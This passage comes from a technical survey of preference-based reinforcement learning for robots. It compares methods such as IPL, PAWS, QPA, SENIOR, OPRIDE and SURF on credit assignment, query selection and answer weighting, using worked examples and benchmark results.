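If the critic assigns a value of 5 to pulling the handle and 4.5 to the state that follows, and γ is 0.99, the implied reward for the pull is 5 − 0.99 · 4.5, or about 0.55. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) adds up these implied rewards over each clip and uses the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the critic to the human comparisons. It alternates this fitting with the usual updates to the estimated state values, and finally derives a policy from the critic.

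IPL therefore still has a reward for every step, with all the ambiguity that brings. It also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Without one, training can keep adding to all the rewards without increasing the preference loss, and the critic's values grow without limit. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on a hopping dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and success at putting a can in a bin fell from 57.6 to 13.8 percent.

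Hejna and Sadigh's main comparison used the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected on eight locomotion and manipulation datasets. IPL averaged 79.2, the same as Preference Transformer's published results, but a standard reward model that Hejna and Sadigh tuned averaged 83.7. Their tuned version scored 70.2 on the hopping dataset where the standard model had scored only 11.56. Careful tuning and data augmentation apparently mattered more here than the choice between an explicit and an implied reward. IPL's advantages over the tuned model were its smaller size and lower variation between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2.

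### PAWS: copying whole clips in proportion to their quality

PAWS keeps a separate model of advantages, but uses only totals to train both that model and the policy. This avoids the mismatch that arises when a model is trained on totals and then used for its values at single steps.

It begins by fitting a network to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The network's outputs for the steps of a clip add up to the clip's advantage, A(clip). PAWS then gives each recorded clip a weight:

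clip weight = exp(A(clip) / λ)

Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, counting each clip according to its weight:

policy objective = sum over clips of [ clip weight · sum over steps of log π(a | s) ]

The exponential comes from solving a constrained optimisation problem, which is to find the mix of recorded clips with the highest average advantage within a set distance of the original mix. The solution multiplies each clip's share of the original mix by this exponential. A large value of the constant λ makes PAWS copy all clips almost equally, while a small value makes it copy only the few best.

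A good value of λ is hard to guess, so PAWS sets it through the effective sample size, which measures how many clips really contribute:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose four clips have advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| λ | Share of the total weight for each clip | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86%, 12%, 2%, 0% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 2.1 |
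| 4 | 35%, 27%, 21%, 17% | 3.7 |

With four equal weights, the effective sample size would be 4. On Meta-World, the team set the effective sample size to 10 percent of the number of clips, then used a search to find the λ that produced it.

The ambiguity about single steps matters less here, as the earlier gripper example shows. Whether the model assigns 2 to "grasp" or 2 to "drop", the total is 2 for reach, grasp, drop and 0 for reach, miss, miss. With λ = 2, PAWS gives the better clip a weight of 2.72 and the worse one a weight of 1 under either model. After reaching, its policy grasps with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent.

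If the weights came from single steps, the result would depend on which model training happened to produce. With the "grasp" model, the policy would again grasp 73 percent of the time. The "drop" model would give "grasp" and "miss" equal weights, so the policy would grasp only half the time.

But PAWS also trains the policy to copy the drop as strongly as the grasp. From these two clips alone, the policy would learn to drop the object after every grasp. Adding a clip of reach, grasp, hold with a total of 4 would give "hold" a weight of 7.39 against 2.72 for "drop", so the policy would hold on after 73 percent of grasps. Like the standard loss, PAWS has to rely on comparisons between clips to correct mistakes within them.

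#### Results on ten Meta-World tasks

The table gives average success rates, in percent, from the 2026 tests mentioned earlier, in which a scripted teacher compared clips from four policies of different quality. The averages cover ten tasks, with ten runs per task. Each figure is the best result reached during training, so all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

| Method | 50 answers | 500 answers |
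|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 500 answers, PAWS led Preference Transformer by almost five points and behaviour cloning by 21. It did especially well at opening a door, where the simple network reached 98 percent and Preference Transformer 87. With 50 answers, the lead over Preference Transformer was at most 1.5 points. The margins of error on single tasks were as large as 15 points, so this lead is weak evidence that PAWS is better.

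Behaviour cloning does not use the answers, yet it gained 11 points between the two columns. The larger set evidently contained more behaviour to copy, so part of PAWS's improvement must also come from the extra clips rather than the extra answers.

PAWS did less well at opening a drawer. With 500 answers, CPL succeeded in 79 percent of attempts and the two versions of PAWS in 74 and 75 percent. With 50 answers, P-IQL succeeded in 58 percent, behaviour cloning in 54 percent, and the two versions of PAWS in 44 and 40 percent. Behaviour cloning also beat PAWS at pulling a lever and inserting a peg with 50 answers.

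The fixed effective sample size may explain some of these failures. Fifty comparisons involve at most 100 clips, so with an effective sample size of 10 percent, the policy learns from the equivalent of about ten clips. The team varied this setting on three tasks, including drawer opening and peg insertion. With 500 comparisons, 10 percent worked best, but with 50, a much larger share worked best. PAWS might therefore do better with few comparisons than the table suggests, though somebody would have to choose the setting without seeing the test results.

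On four simulated running and walking tasks, the better version of PAWS had the highest return with both 50 and 500 answers. The version with the simple network did not always beat its rivals. With 50 answers on one running task, it scored 810, while behaviour cloning scored 1,019, although *PAWS* reports that both versions beat every rival on all four tasks. PAWS also did better than its rivals in a small study with human answers on two of the Meta-World tasks.

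### How much do whole-clip weights help?

PAWS tested the central idea by comparing whole-clip weights with weights based on each step's own advantage, using the same kind of advantage model for both. With 500 answers, the simple network's success rate rose from 67 percent with per-step weights to 78 percent with whole-clip weights, and the transformer's rose from 63 to 78 percent. With 50 answers, the simple network's rate rose from 40 to 51 percent and the transformer's from 44 to 52 percent.

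This is good evidence that the step values were unreliable and that adding them up helped, but it does not show that every method using step values loses 11 to 15 points. P-IQL and Preference Transformer also use step values and reached 70.7 and 73.5 percent. Both train a critic, which combines the values of many steps into an estimate of what follows each action, and this may smooth out some of the errors.

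The team also trained one transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips. For policy training, they then cut the clips into shorter pieces and gave each piece its own weight.

| Steps sharing one weight | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 78.2 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 64.3 |

At eight steps, most of the benefit over single-step weights had gone. Errors that cancel out over 64 steps apparently remain large over eight.

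Another test varied the length of the clips that the teacher compared. The team kept 1,000 clips in each dataset and used more comparisons when the clips were shorter, so that the advantage model trained on about the same number of steps. The two kinds of weight are identical for single-step clips. As the clips grew longer, single-step weighting got much worse, with most of the drop by about 16 steps, while PAWS stayed far more stable. That may be why Verma and Metcalf saw little difference between 50 and 200 steps, since both lengths are well past 16.

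These datasets were large, with 10,000 comparisons for the 64-step clips. More answers did not fix the step values, which casts some doubt on the idea that too few answers are the main cause of flat or arbitrary rewards. But all the comparisons came from the same 1,000 clips. If two movements always occurred together in those clips, comparing the clips more often would not separate their effects.

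Very long clips can cause problems even for methods that use whole-clip scores. Assmus and colleagues train a policy online with neither a reward model nor a critic. Several people judge each pair of clips, and the method converts the share who prefer clip A into an estimated difference in return. If three out of four prefer A, the estimate is ln 3, or about 1.1. The method then multiplies this estimate by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take all the actions in the two clips. Clips of intermediate length did best in both their theory and a small experiment.

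#### Do the policies rank single steps correctly?

The team also checked how closely the trained policies matched the expert's on individual steps. For each clip, they ranked the recorded actions by how likely the expert policy was to take them, then did the same for the learned policy. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relation. It averaged 0.22 for whole-clip weights and 0.05 for single-step weights.

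Ignoring differences within a clip leads to a better ranking within it, probably because differences between clips gradually separate the good actions from the bad, as they do with the standard loss.

Still, 0.22 is a weak correlation. On sweeping an object into a hole, the correlation for whole-clip weights was 0.00, yet PAWS succeeded in 74 percent of attempts, more than any other method in the comparison. On lever pulling the correlation was −0.26, and PAWS again had the highest success rate. A policy can evidently do these tasks well even when the weights don't match the expert's judgment of which moments were good.

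### Does this solve credit assignment or avoid it?

PAWS trains a policy without credit for single steps by giving every step in a clip the same weight. This works well if the quality of the behaviour is steady throughout the clip. The test data had this property, because each clip came from one policy, and a poor policy tends to be poor at every step. The PAWS paper argues that real recordings are similar, because some human operators are more skilled than others. It predicts that single-step weights would do better when good and bad actions alternate, as in datasets that add random noise to an expert's movements, but it does not test such data.

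A skilled operator can also make one serious mistake, such as making the arm drop an object after 60 excellent steps. If the person comparing clips prefers another one because of the drop, PAWS may give all 60 good steps a low weight. This does little harm if the same movements appear in more successful clips, but if the clip contains the only good example of a difficult grasp, the policy may never learn that grasp. A method with accurate step rewards could reject only the drop and still learn from the grasp.

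PAWS does no planning of its own, so a clip's score has to reflect what the actions will lead to after the clip ends, and the person comparing clips has to judge this. People can often do so, as when they prefer a van that drives towards its destination. They will find it harder when the consequences appear much later or when they don't know the task well. It was easier for the scripted teacher, because the expert policy that guided its answers had already learned the long-term consequences from the true reward.

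### Subgoals for long tasks

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a consequence that appears late. A simulated robot arranging a tea tray puts the kettle where it leaves no room for the mug. The kettle is on the tray, so the step looks like a success, but when the robot later tries to add the mug, it knocks the kettle off the counter. Someone who saw only a short clip of the first placement could easily approve of it.

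The VADAR method uses a list of subgoals instead of comparisons. At each step of training, a program records which subgoals are complete. One critic learns a separate value for every subgoal from each step of experience. The reward for a subgoal is −1 per step until it is complete and a small bonus afterwards. By default, the policy maximises the combined values of the unfinished subgoals that come after the current one. Placing the kettle badly lowers the expected value of placing the mug, so training favours leaving room for the mug. The trained policy can run without the list of subgoals.

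Saxena and colleagues compared VADAR with a reward model trained on preferences. The reward model started with about 500 stored attempts, including failures from policies at several stages of training, because a model trained only on successes could not recognise failure. It could then get up to 10,000 further comparisons during training. VADAR still did better on the hardest tasks and was the only method that reliably learned to load a dishwasher.

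In a closer comparison, Saxena and colleagues trained a separate preference-based reward model for each subgoal and combined the rewards the way VADAR combines its values. This method did worse than VADAR on all four tasks. On soaking a pan, it learned faster than VADAR at first but ended lower. On the tea tray and the dishwasher, it never improved on its starting policy. They suspect that small errors in the learned rewards add up over a long task.

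These results are weaker evidence about human comparisons than they might appear, because a program generated all the preferences. In the main comparison, the program judged whole attempts and preferred successes to failures. Such preferences contain very little information about single steps, far less than a person could give by comparing short clips of partial progress. VADAR, by contrast, received exact information about progress at every step.

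When someone can list the subgoals and a program can check them, using that information directly seems better than trying to recover it from comparisons. A vision-language model can do some of the checking. On the pan task, its labels led to a final success rate similar to that with exact labels. But a list of completed subgoals would not show whether the robot set the mug down gently or banged it against the tray, which a person comparing two clips could see.

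## Which pairs of clips should the person be asked about?

The methods described so far are meant to get more information from each answer. Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask better questions, for example by having the person compare clips that differ only at the moment that matters. A program that looked for such pairs could work out how much credit that moment deserves from very few answers.

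In simulation, carefully chosen questions often lead to better policies than random ones, mostly on harder tasks. But asking about the pairs of clips the reward model is least certain about is not always best. Researchers have rarely checked whether better questions produce better rewards for single steps.

### The ideal question

The best question is the one whose answer would, on average, improve the final policy the most. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of information:

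value of asking = P(A preferred) · (return after the answer "A") + P(B preferred) · (return after the answer "B") − (return without asking)

To calculate this for one pair of clips, a program would have to refit the reward model twice, once for each possible answer, and train a new policy each time. With 1,000 candidate pairs, it would need 2,000 full training runs before asking the person anything. It would also have to score the new policies by the person's true reward, which is what it is trying to learn. The PEBBLE paper, by Lee and colleagues, calls the calculation intractable because it requires an average over everything the updated policy might do. Practical rules instead estimate something easier to calculate, usually how much an answer would change the reward model.

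### Rules based on uncertainty and variety

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random from the stored behaviour. The other rules usually start by scoring a large random batch of candidate pairs.

Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, compares the predictions of the networks in an ensemble. With three networks, the score is:

disagreement = variance of P₁(A preferred), P₂(A preferred) and P₃(A preferred)

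Entropy sampling needs only one prediction, p, and favours pairs for which it is close to 0.5:

entropy = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

Coverage sampling chooses varied pairs without using the predictions. It joins the states of both clips in each candidate pair into one list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. It then picks points one by one so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen one. Hybrid rules first keep the most uncertain pairs and then pick a varied selection from them, which should prevent many nearly identical questions in one session.

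Robotics researchers developed two more rules for rewards with only a few unknowns. They write the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the gripper's distance from the object, and keep a large set of candidate weightings that could explain the answers so far. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that would rule out the largest share of the candidates even if the person gave the less informative answer:

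volume removed = the smaller of 1 − (average P(A preferred)) and 1 − (average P(B preferred))

The averages here run over the candidates. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use the information gain instead:

information gain = (entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of each candidate's prediction)

The first part is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second part measures how unsure the person would be when answering, which would remain even if the program had an exact model of what they wanted. A question therefore scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person would find the question easy.

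### Applying the rules to the grasp and the drop

In the earlier gripper example, the person preferred clip A (reach, grasp, drop) to clip B (reach, miss, miss). One candidate reward gave 2 to "grasp" and another gave 2 to "drop", and both fit that answer equally well. Clip C is reach, grasp, hold. Clip D is new and starts with the object in the gripper, after which the arm drops it and misses twice. The table gives scores for four possible next questions, assuming the two candidates are equally likely.

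| Next question | Prediction from "grasp" | Prediction from "drop" | Disagreement | Entropy of average | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B again | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C over A | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.036 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| C over D | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B over an identical clip | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |

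Given only the first two questions, disagreement sampling picks C against A, whose answer can determine how to assign the credit. C against D is an even better question because it is easier to answer. A person who cared only about grasping would clearly prefer C to D, but would have no preference between C and A and would have to guess.

The last row shows why questions should be easy for the person to answer. Two identical clips get the highest possible score for both entropy and volume removed, because nobody can predict which one the person will pick. But the choice would be arbitrary, so the answer would be worthless. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the volume-removal rule. Identical clips may be rare in practice, but nearly identical ones are common, and people are more likely to make mistakes on them.

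Disagreement sampling avoids identical clips but fails when all the networks share an error. The networks in an ensemble usually have the same structure and learn from the same answers, differing mainly in their random starting weights. If all three had learned the "drop" reward, each would give a probability of 0.119 that the person prefers C to A. The variance would be zero, so the method would not prioritise the comparison that could expose the mistake.

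These rules are also limited to recorded behaviour. Comparing steady holding with repeated grasping and dropping would distinguish between the earlier rewards "grasp 2, hold 2" and "grasp 4, drop −2", but the program can present this comparison only once the stored data contain both behaviours.

### Tests in PEBBLE and B-Pref

Christiano and colleagues had already found that disagreement sampling made results worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE tests were somewhat more favourable. With 1,400 answers and ten runs per rule, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, but made no difference on two easier tasks, a two-legged walker and a running robot. On the robot arm tasks, the uncertainty rules made little difference for closing a drawer and opening a window, but generally did better than uniform sampling on the four harder tasks.

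For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested more rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Adding it to an uncertainty rule did not help.

One of these tests seems to contradict the argument for easy questions. The scripted teacher answered "equal" whenever the two clips' true totals were close. The uncertainty rules received more "equal" answers than the other rules did, yet they led to higher returns. But "equal" can be a useful answer. If one network predicts 0.5 for C over A and another predicts 0.119, an answer of "equal" supports the first. This teacher also recognised every close pair, whereas a person might guess, so such tests probably make hard questions look more useful than they would be with people.

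B-Pref found no large gain on most tasks from asking more questions at the start or at the end, compared with asking the same number in every session. The first schedule doubled the size of the first session and the second halved it, while the total number of questions stayed the same.

### Questions about behaviour the robot has abandoned

These gains may be modest because the rules improve the reward model in the wrong places. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a simple navigation task, in which an agent has to cross a square as quickly as possible. They ran PEBBLE with uniform and disagreement sampling and plotted the clips each rule selected. Most came from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited.

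The same thing can happen when an arm learns to open a drawer. Even after the arm has learned to reach the handle reliably, the replay buffer contains thousands of early steps in which it flailed in a far corner. The reward model may be very uncertain about that corner, so disagreement sampling selects clips from it. The person's answers make the reward model more accurate there but don't help the arm learn to pull the drawer open.

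On-policy methods largely avoid this problem, because they learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues wanted to keep the advantages of a replay buffer, so their method, QPA, changes two things:

1. It picks pairs at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten.
2. It trains the critic on an equal mix of records from those recent trajectories and records from the whole buffer. This makes the critic more accurate in the same region where the new answers have improved the reward.

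QPA also makes extra training data by cutting about 20 pairs of shorter clips from each pair that the person judged and giving each shorter pair the same answer as the original. This could make credit assignment worse, because a cut may remove the moment that decided the answer and leave the answer attached to steps that had nothing to do with it. The risk is small if the cuts remove only a small part of each clip. *SENIOR* later ran QPA with cuts that kept 35 to 45 steps of each 50-step clip.

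#### How much recent clips help

Hu and colleagues tested QPA with a scripted teacher on six tasks in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and on three arm tasks, with five runs each. Given the same number of answers, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE and SURF on all six body tasks. They also report gains on the arm tasks, where results varied more between runs. Drawing 20 or 50 percent of the questions from the whole buffer made performance worse on the body tasks they tried, which supports the idea that questions about old behaviour waste answers.

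The comparison with PEBBLE doesn't isolate question selection, however, because QPA also changes the replay scheme. When Hu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, asking about recent clips helped, but the full advantage also required the new replay scheme. On some tasks, the replay scheme helped slightly even without the questions about recent clips.

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in a different way. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce the behaviour they show, so an old clip can still qualify if the robot would do the same thing today. They report that PoLiCER consistently beat existing methods on walking and manipulation tasks, but it also includes a reset mechanism, so the gain may not all come from how it chooses questions.

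Recent clips also show any mistake in the reward that the robot has learned to exploit, so the person can correct it. But they may all look alike, especially late in training, which would make the questions hard to answer.

### Pairs that are easy to tell apart

*SENIOR* selects pairs that are meant to be easy for a person to compare. It picks clips in which the robot moves a lot and in different directions.

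The rule first measures movement through the density of the gripper's positions within a clip. If the gripper stays in one place, its positions are tightly packed and the density at each step is high. The score for a pair is:

motion score = 1 / (sum of the densities in clip A + sum of the densities in clip B)

The program keeps the 30 percent of random pairs with the highest motion scores. For each clip in these pairs, it finds the main direction of movement, v, by principal component analysis, which fits a line along which the positions vary most. It then selects the pairs with the lowest similarity:

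similarity = v(A) · v(B)

This measure is flawed because principal component analysis finds the line the gripper moved along but not which way it moved, so the sign of v is arbitrary. Two clips in which the gripper moves left could get a similarity of either 1 or −1.

SENIOR also changes how the robot explores. It adds a bonus for gripper positions that are common in the preference data but that the robot has rarely visited:

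exploration bonus ∝ (density in the preference data) / (density in the robot's own experience)

The bonus guides the robot towards places that seem relevant to the task, which produces better clips for later questions. It shrinks over time.

#### Results on six arm tasks

The team added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to MRN and compared both versions with existing methods. The table gives success rates in percent after a million steps, averaged over five runs. M-RUNE combines MRN with RUNE's exploration bonus.

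| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | M-RUNE | SENIOR with PEBBLE | SENIOR with MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 250 | 82 | 90 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| Close a window | 250 | 60 | 26 | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| Press a handle | 250 | 42 | 80 | 76 | 94 | 100 |
| Open a window | 250 | 20 | 36 | 78 | 68 | 90 |
| Open a door | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 42 | 80 | 100 |
| Unlock a door | 1,000 | 52 | 28 | 66 | 84 | 96 |
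| Average | | 53 | 53 | 70 | 86 | 97 |

SENIOR raised PEBBLE's average by 33 points. On door locking, it nearly reached 100 percent with 250 answers, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. Removing either the selection rule or the exploration bonus made the MRN version worse, but it still beat plain MRN. The selection rule mattered most for locking the door and the exploration bonus for pressing the handle, so both contribute to the gain in the table. The team later tried policies trained with SENIOR on a real arm.

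It is not clear why the selection rule helped. The team designed it to make comparisons easier for people, but a scripted teacher answered every question in these tests by adding up the true rewards, so it could compare any two clips perfectly. The benefit must have come from something else, perhaps because clips with more movement cover more of the task. Easier questions could give SENIOR an additional advantage with people, since making 10 percent of the answers wrong badly hurt performance on the two tasks where the team tested this.

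Surprisingly, QPA's average was the same as PEBBLE's, and it did much worse than PEBBLE on closing the window and unlocking the door. Hu and colleagues had reported a gain on door unlocking in their own tests. The *SENIOR* team let QPA choose from the last 30 or 60 trajectories, whereas Hu and colleagues used ten for most tasks, so QPA's questions may have covered older behaviour in the *SENIOR* tests. With five runs per task, chance may also explain part of the difference. Either way, asking about recent clips is not reliably better for robot arms.

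### Choosing from a fixed dataset

An offline method has no recent behaviour of its own to ask about, but it can still waste answers on behaviour that a good policy would avoid. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, address this by looking for disagreement about long-term value instead of immediate reward. They train several reward models on the answers so far, and then train a value function with each one. The program selects the two clips that maximise:

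| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. If V₁ gives 5 to clip A and 3 to clip B, while V₂ gives them 2 and 4, the score is |(5 − 2) − (3 − 4)| = 4. V₁ ranks A higher and V₂ ranks B higher, so the person's answer would favour one function over the other. If V₂ gave 4 to A and 2 to B instead, the score would be zero, because both functions would rate A above B by the same amount.

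OPRIDE asks one question at a time and retrains after every answer. When it finally trains the policy, it also lowers the discount factor wherever the value functions differ most, so future rewards count for less there. Discount factors of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well. This makes the policy less likely to favour actions whose value was overestimated.

Yang and colleagues allowed only ten answers per task. They report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE on ten Meta-World tasks, though the scores they list for the individual tasks average 67.3. A rival method that chooses questions by their expected information scored 57.0, Preference Transformer 31.4, and a method based on disagreement sampling 30.4. OPRIDE's lead was smaller on the maze tasks, where it scored 56.8 and the closest rival scored 52.8.

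A more direct test kept the lower discount factor and changed only the selection rule:

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Press a button on a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Close a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
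| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

This is the strongest evidence here that the choice of question can matter a lot. Disagreement sampling did slightly worse than random choice on average, while OPRIDE's rule added 25 points. Much of the gain came from the peg-insertion and sweeping tasks, but OPRIDE also led by an average of more than ten points on the other five. Disagreement sampling may have done badly because, after only a few answers, differences between the networks mostly reflect their random starting weights.

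### How many questions theory says are necessary

Yang and colleagues also proved a bound for an idealised version of their method, which chooses pairs of policies rather than stored clips. The gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stored trajectories, and the second to the square root of the number of answers. Halving the second term therefore takes about four times as many answers, and collecting more answers cannot make up for a dataset that is too small.

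For online learning, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine random exploration with experimental design, the statistical study of how to choose informative measurements. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After each batch of answers, their algorithm estimates the weights, then draws random weights around the estimate, with a wider spread where the estimate is less certain. It trains a policy for each draw. Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling explores in a similar way, but the guarantees in the 2025 paper also cover continuous states, provided that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

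In a version that asks a question every round and only explores, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best return grows roughly as:

κ · d³ / ε²

Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by eight. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1 divided by the slope of the S-shaped preference curve, so it is larger when the curve can get flatter. This reciprocal is 4 when the clips have equal totals but about 150 when the totals differ by 5. If the person is almost certain to prefer one clip, the answer helps show which clip is better but reveals very little about how much better it is.

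A second version of the algorithm collects many pairs before asking about any of them. It then repeatedly chooses the question that most increases the determinant of M, the matrix from the earlier linear regression example that records what the comparisons have tested so far. A larger determinant means less overall uncertainty about the weights. After the answer "A over B", asking the same question again would multiply the determinant by 1.86, and asking about C and A would multiply it by 2.86. Asking about two identical clips would leave it unchanged. Choosing questions one by one gives at least 63 percent of the information gain of the best possible selection. The program can send the whole batch to several people at once, and it stops early if the chosen questions provide as much information as asking about every pair once.

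Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested three versions on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with ten runs each and at most 150 scripted answers. All three performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward, and the version with experimental design needed far fewer answers than the others. This result is encouraging, but the task is simple, and the saving depends on the problem. Earlier theory shows that, in the worst case, an algorithm can keep its regret low only if the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The algorithm also has to train a new policy in every round, which would be slow on a physical robot.

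### Better policies without better credit

Nearly all of these experiments measured returns or success rates, which can improve even if the rewards for single steps do not. In the OPRIDE experiments, Yang and colleagues also trained policies with a reward of zero at every step. These policies scored 57.5 on pushing an object, almost the same as OPRIDE's 59.1 and far above the 16.7 that Preference Transformer reached with ten answers. A zero reward contains no information about credit, so the offline algorithm evidently learned much of this task just by staying close to the recorded behaviour. On sweeping, however, the zero-reward policies scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5, so the reward model must have learned something useful from OPRIDE's questions there.

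QPA's results show a different gap between returns and credit. In the navigation task, its learned reward differed from the true reward at each step and penalised detours more strictly, so the policy learned faster. When answers continued throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC with the true reward, and on the running Quadruped it reached a higher score. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward includes some information about long-term consequences. If so, a reward that matches the true one less closely at each step can be more useful for training, and a simple correlation between the two would not show this.

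B-Pref plotted learned rewards against true ones at each step, but not to compare selection rules. OPRIDE's test of three rules, each given the same number of answers, was well suited to such a comparison because the true rewards were available, but the paper reports only the policies' returns.

The linear example suggests that no single question is best for all the steps. After the answer "A over B", the variance of the difference between the "grasp" and "drop" rewards is 2. Asking about C and D lowers it to 1.40, while asking about C and A lowers it only to 1.65. The variance of the difference between "grasp" and "hold" starts at 1.86, and here asking about C and A is better, lowering it to 1.60 compared with 1.81 for C and D. C and D differ at every step, so the answer is informative overall but spreads the credit over more movements. SENIOR favours clips that show movement in different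 directions. This could have the same effect, making the questions easier to answer but leaving it less clear which movement led to the preference.

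## Should some answers count for more than others?

After a person has answered, a program can give some answers more weight, ignore those that look wrong, or add comparisons that nobody judged. In simulation, these methods helped most when answers were very scarce or often wrong. They do much less to identify which moment in a clip led to the preference, because they mostly act on whole comparisons.

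### What an answer weight can change

An answer weight, u, multiplies the loss for one whole comparison, whereas the step weights w(t) described earlier act inside a clip's score. With both in place, the loss and its gradient are:

loss = sum over all answers of u · (−ln p)

gradient for step t of the preferred clip = −u · (1 − p) · w(t)

Here p is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's answer. In the earlier example, a clip of reach, grasp and drop had step weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and an answer with p = 0.71 pushed the three rewards up by 0.03, 0.23 and 0.03. Doubling the answer weight doubles these pushes to 0.06, 0.46 and 0.06, so the grasp still gets eight times as much credit as either of the other steps.

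Weighting an answer can move credit indirectly if the same steps also appear in other comparisons. Suppose training uses the standard loss, all rewards start at zero, and the person gives two answers. The first prefers A (reach, grasp, drop) to B (reach, miss, miss), and the second prefers C (reach, grasp, hold) to A. The table shows the total push on each reward for three weights on the second answer.

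| Weight of "C over A" | grasp | drop | hold | miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |

Giving an answer more weight gives the grasp and the drop different credit, but only because the person has already answered a question that distinguishes them. In a neural network, shared parameters spread this effect to similar steps in other clips.

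### SURF: labels from the reward model itself

A replay buffer contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could judge. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, used the reward model to label some of them. Their program predicts the winner of each extra pair and keeps the prediction as a label only if its probability is above a threshold, which was 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task:

loss = loss on the teacher's answers + λ · loss on the confident machine-made labels

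A confident label counts as much as a real answer when λ is 1. Each training batch included four extra pairs for every judged pair, although many of the extra pairs fell below the threshold.

SURF also crops the two clips in a pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the original label. As with QPA's similar cuts, a crop may remove the moment that determined the person's answer.

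In the 2022 tests, which used a scripted teacher, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six arm tasks, and on four of them it matched SAC trained with the true reward. SURF needed 400 answers to learn to open a window, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500 in its own paper. SURF's machine-made labels and its cropping each helped on a walking task with 100 answers.

Later tests were less favourable to SURF. It matched PEBBLE on arm tasks in Verma and Metcalf's experiments and did worse in a 2025 comparison. Park and colleagues found their largest gains on walking with only 50 or 100 answers, so a shortage of answers doesn't fully explain these weaker results.

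#### How a confident label can reinforce a mistake

A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the clips' totals. The flat reward in the earlier 25-step example gave a gap of 5, so a label can pass the threshold even if the reward model credits every step equally.

Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned a reward of 5 for "drop" and 0 for everything else. It then gives A a 0.993 probability of being preferred to C, so SURF could label A the winner, although the person would choose C. Training on this label raises the learned reward for "drop" and lowers it for "hold".

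The push is only 0.007, and a human answer of "C over A" would push about 150 times as hard in the other direction. The mistake is more dangerous if the person never compares such a pair, which can happen with disagreement sampling when all the networks share the error.

Cropping can make the push much larger, because SURF labels the full clips and then trains on the crops. If the crop of A is "reach, grasp" and the crop of C is "grasp, hold", both have a total of 0 and the predicted probability is 0.5. The label "A" then lowers "hold" by 0.5, even though the drop that produced the label was cropped out. Three-step clips exaggerate the problem, since real crops remove a smaller share of the behaviour.

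### Meta-Reward-Net: checking the critic against the answers

In 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, proposed using each answer a second time, to check the critic. Their method, MRN, keeps the usual loss but regularly adds these steps:

1. It copies the critic and gives the copy one training update with the current learned rewards.
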